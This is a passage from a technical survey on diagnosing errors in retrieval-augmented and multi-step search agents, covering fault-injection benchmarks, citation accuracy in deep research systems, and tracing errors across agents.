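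Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, examined where such reports come from. Four open models, given either a supporting or an irrelevant document, answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. They usually reported the document as their source if it supported the answer and their own knowledge if it did not. After the model had answered, the researchers swapped the document's stored internal state for that of another document, and the report stayed the same. When they instead swapped the stored state of the question and answer for that of a run with a different document, every report changed to match that run.

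The models therefore decided what to report using traces left by the process of answering, not by rereading the document. Those traces may record that the document supported the answer, that the model used it, or both, and the experiments do not separate these possibilities. A model that read "The capital of France is Paris" but took the answer from memory might still name the document as its source.

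## Systems that alternate between searching and writing

Most of the tests described so far rely on a single hand-over of passages from the search to the writing. A search agent, which decides after each search whether to search again or answer, has many hand-overs. In the earlier notation, with $u_t$ for the query at step $t$ and $n_t$ for whatever the model carries forward from that step:

$$u_t = G(q, n_{t-1}), \qquad C_t = R(u_t, D, k), \qquad n_t = G(q, n_{t-1}, C_t)$$

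The generator runs both before and after the retriever, so misreading a passage at one step can lead the model to write a bad query at the next.

### A misreading that becomes a bad query

To answer one MuSiQue question, a system must name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. The middle column below shows a correct run from *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026). The right-hand column shows an invented run in which the first passages also mention Malaysia, and the model wrongly identifies Malaysia as Husodo's country of birth.

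| Step | Correct run | Run with a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Country of birth | Indonesia | Malaysia |
| 2. New country that shared a commission with it | East Timor | Singapore |
| 3. President of the new country | Francisco Guterres | Tharman Shanmugaratnam |

In the faulty run, the retriever may have returned good passages for every query it received. An investigator who looks for East Timor in the passages from steps two and three will not find it, and could easily blame the search. The investigator will also find nothing wrong in the last step, because its passages name Singapore's president. The investigator can find the mistake only by comparing the model's first conclusion with the first passages.

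The same misreading could have been harmless if the second query had included the commission's name. The search would then probably have returned a passage naming Indonesia and East Timor, and the agent could still have reached the right answer.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs failed runs and distinguishes two reasons for missing evidence. A "retriever error" occurs when a sound query fails to bring back the evidence, and a "search error" occurs when faulty reasoning misdirects the query. A search error looks like a retrieval failure, but under the definitions used here it counts as a generator failure.

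The two are hard to tell apart. Jiao and colleagues trained small models to label each failed run with an error type and its earliest faulty step. Their error-type labels matched a larger model's for 89.1% of retriever errors but only 62.0% of search errors. The larger model's labels may be wrong, so these figures measure how well the small models match it.

When the two models agreed on the error type, the repair corrected 22.1% of failed runs, compared with 10.5% when they disagreed. But starting from scratch without a diagnosis also corrected 6.9% to 16.6%, depending on the agent and model. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that it removed the cause of the failure.

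### Injecting a fault at a known step

Pothuru and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, in which the faulty step is known because the researchers create the fault themselves:

1. An agent answers a multi-step question correctly.
2. The researchers go back to one step and spoil its evidence. They may remove the passages, replace them with irrelevant ones, or add a false or outdated claim.
3. The agent continues from there, writing new queries and running new searches.
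4. If the final answer is now wrong, several methods try to name the spoiled step.

A second set of experiments used a subtler fault, which changed one fact in an otherwise relevant passage.

The *coverage rule* looks for the words of the reference answer in each step's passages and attributes the error to the first step with too few of them. The *judge model* reads the whole run. The two *repair tests* rerun the search at one step on clean documents and check whether the answer becomes correct. One keeps the passages from all other steps unchanged, and the other lets the agent redo everything after the repair. Both tests start at step one and stop at the first repair that corrects the answer.

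The table shows the share of failed runs in which each method identified the right step. The runs with retrieval faults used Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-step questions. The runs with altered facts also include some by GPT-4o mini and some on shorter questions.

| | Retrieval fault: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Altered fact: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 43 | 36 | 21 | 91 | 51 | 35 |
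| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repair, other steps kept | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Repair, later steps redone | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

The coverage rule selects step one even when nothing is wrong there, so its 0.91 does not show skill at locating faults. For example, a passage about Satyo Husodo's birthplace has no reason to mention Francisco Guterres, but the rule selects step one because the name is missing. It selected step one in 96 of the 100 runs with retrieval faults. Pothuru and colleagues call this rule "Doctor-RAG", but the system that Jiao and colleagues describe uses a trained model instead, so the zeros are not evidence against that system.

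For retrieval faults at the first two steps, the judge did no better than a random choice among three steps, and it named step three in a third of those runs. At the second step of the altered-fact experiment, the judge was right 25 times out of 51 and the first repair test was right 30 times. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

The repair test that redoes later steps scored 0.14 there, probably because it repairs the earliest steps first. If the fault is at step two, for example, the test still starts by replacing step one and letting the agent continue. If the agent then searches again at step two, finds clean documents, and answers correctly, the test wrongly attributes the error to step one. Any method that selects the earliest step whose replacement corrects the answer has this weakness, unless it also checks what happens when the agent redoes the later steps without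 a repair.

Keeping the other steps unchanged causes a different problem. If a fault at step one led the agent to search for Singapore, clean passages about Indonesia will not help, because the later passages are still about Singapore. Neither test would detect the misreading in the table above, because the passages at step one were already clean.

In one run on the Husodo question, the researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" at step two. The agent replied that the documents did not name the president. The coverage rule traced the failure to step one, the judge traced it to step three, and only the repair test that kept the other steps fixed traced it to step two.

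These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work in a live system, because all four received the reference answer, which would not be available there. The samples are also small. The 21 failures at step three come from only 10 questions, and largely different questions failed at each step, so the scores do not show how accuracy changes with depth. Pothuru and colleagues did not measure how often the agent fails when it resumes without an injected fault, so some of the failures may be unrelated to the fault.

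### Most injected faults did not reach the answer

The scores leave out most runs, because the agent recovered and there was no wrong answer to explain. Of 584 retrieval faults in the three-step test, only 100 led to a wrong answer. Agents also recovered from about 70% of altered facts at the first two steps, but from only 27% at the third, when they had few chances left to search again.

Recovery was easier than it might be in practice because the researchers altered only the passages they gave the agent, not the documents in the collection. If a document itself were wrong, another search could return the same error.

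Altered facts also did not always produce grounding errors. In 60 of 527 runs, the agent repeated the altered value, which the altered passage supports. In another 117 runs, the answer was wrong in some other way.

Unplanned faults can be just as harmless. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked for faults such as unsuitable tools, badly formed queries and blocked pages in runs of the open model MiroThinker-30B. On the GAIA benchmark, 72% of the model's steps had such a fault, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On the harder BrowseComp benchmark, 25% of its steps had one, but it answered 17% of the questions correctly. Counting faulty steps is therefore a poor way to explain wrong answers.

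An agent can also stop searching too early, which a system with one fixed search cannot do. In another benchmark, a judge model found that GPT-5 mini had stopped before gathering enough evidence on 75 of 100 questions. GPT-5 mini answered 41 questions correctly, so at least 16 of its correct answers came from runs that stopped early.

### Giving search and synthesis to different roles

Making the agent write down its conclusions after every search is one way to restore some separation. In *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one model alternates between two roles. The Planner sees only the question and a running summary, and either writes a query or gives the final answer. The Synthesizer reads the new passages and rewrites the summary, but cannot search or answer.

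This lets someone compare the new summary with the passages at every step, before the next query. It does not fully separate searching from writing, because the Planner does both.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way. It averaged 50.7% on five search benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier agent of that size. However, this average includes a second attempt whenever the model's first answer failed to address the question. Without second attempts, three of the five scores fall by 5 to 9 points. Even if the other two stayed the same, the average would be 46.6%, almost equal to the earlier agent's.

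For a better test of the design, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary agent, which keeps its reasoning and search results in one growing text, using the same questions and teacher model. Before reinforcement learning, the two-role agent averaged 44.1% and the ordinary one 32.6%. This difference shows the combined effect of separate roles and a running summary. They also tested each design by prompting Claude Opus 4.5 without further training, which gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes. The ordinary agent scored 60.6%, an agent with a running summary but no separate roles scored 63.2%, and the two-role agent scored 66.1%.

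Because the roles are separate, each can also be replaced on its own. Replacing the Synthesizer with an untrained model lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 58.9% to 41.5%, while replacing the Planner lowered it to 17.8%. But the Planner also writes the final answer, and a poor one gives the Synthesizer worse passages, so the larger drop does not prove that planning causes most failures.

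Wu and colleagues describe two recurring failures. In the first, the summary keeps two facts but loses the link between them. For the Husodo question, it might record that East Timor is a new country and that Indonesia set up a commission, but not that the two countries set it up together. The agent has retrieved enough evidence, but the Planner has not received it. An investigator who checks only the retrieved passages would blame the Planner, although the Synthesizer lost the link.

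In the second, the Synthesizer accepts a wrong but authoritative-looking source early. Later searches tend to be aimed at confirming it, and the model interprets correct evidence to fit what it has already written. The final answer may agree with the summary and with at least one passage, so a check for support could miss the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest searching again whenever new evidence conflicts with the summary.

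### Audit trails for individual claims

A log of queries and pages shows what an agent did, but not which evidence led to which conclusion. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents also store a graph. Its nodes are source excerpts, reasoning steps and final claims, and its links show whether one node supports or contradicts another. They propose four measures:

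- *Coverage*: the share of claims that have a complete path back to sources.
- *Soundness*: the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency*: the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort*: the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In the faulty Husodo run, a reader could follow the graph from Singapore's president back to "born in Malaysia" and find that no passage supports this link, without having to reconstruct the run from a log.

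The proposal is a position paper, and it illustrates the difference between systems with and without such a graph but does not test it experimentally. Models' explanations of what their answers relied on are unreliable, so even a complete path in the graph may represent a justification that the model did not use. A broken path is still good evidence that support is missing.

### Citation accuracy in deep research systems

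Deep research systems are search agents that write long reports with citations. Published figures for their citation accuracy vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so these figures do not show whether citations have become better or worse.

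In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the cited page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported the claims only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with the other proprietary models in between.

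Support also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the scoring may explain part of it. The judge compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so it could mark a claim that combines facts from two pages as unsupported by either, and an agent that reads more pages probably writes more such claims. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, even though the citation may not have been meant to cover them.

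### Tracing a report's errors to one agent

Some deep research systems divide the work among several agents, so each one can be tested against its own inputs. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. Their method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations do not support. A judge model checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence had support for it in its inputs and carried over the right citations. If both are true, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting text and repeats the check, until it finds an error or reaches a source document.

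Citations fully supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Only about 31% of AI-Q's errors were grounding errors, meaning claims that went beyond the agent's inputs. The rest were citation faults, such as a missing source. Grounding errors may therefore have affected roughly 13% of the AI-Q sentences that needed citations ($0.413 \times 0.31$). In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims.

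Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report. But when they sampled sentences from each agent, they found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of those from the researcher, the agent that writes the notes. The results differ partly because many notes never reach the report, and partly because tracing errors backwards attributes more of them to later agents. For example, if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator copies it without a citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator.

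The diagnosis suggested two changes to AI-Q: giving the orchestrator excerpts from sources instead of the researcher's notes, and telling it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70% on a larger set of tasks, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gain is uncertain. The method's labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

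### Which single-pass tests still work

Each step of an agent resembles a small RAG system, so tests that need only the inputs and outputs of one step still work. They require a fuller evidence record that includes every query, set of passages, and version of the model's notes, as well as the point at which the agent stopped.

| Test | At one step | Over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence sufficient? | Still works if the question is the step's own query. Somebody must also judge whether that query was sensible. | Still works on all the passages together, but misses facts that the notes lost. |
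| Do the passages support the claim? | Still works for the conclusions the model carries forward. | Still works, but does not show where an unsupported claim began. |
| Did the search find the facts in the reference answer? | Misleading, because early steps should find other facts. Each step needs its own reference. | Measures the queries and the retriever together. |
| Does oracle evidence correct the error? | Shows whether the model can reach the right conclusion at that step. | Changes the later queries too, so the gain does not belong to one stage. |
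| Which generator is better with the same passages? | Still works when every generator replays the same stored step. | Loses its meaning, because each generator finds different passages. |

When a system alternates between searching and writing, the effect of removing a passage is harder to interpret. Once the agent in the Husodo example has found East Timor's president, deleting the passage about Husodo's birthplace from the final prompt may barely change the probability of the answer, even though the agent might never have searched for East Timor without that passage. To measure this earlier influence, an investigator has to remove the passage at step one, let the agent continue, and compare several such runs with several that keep the passage.
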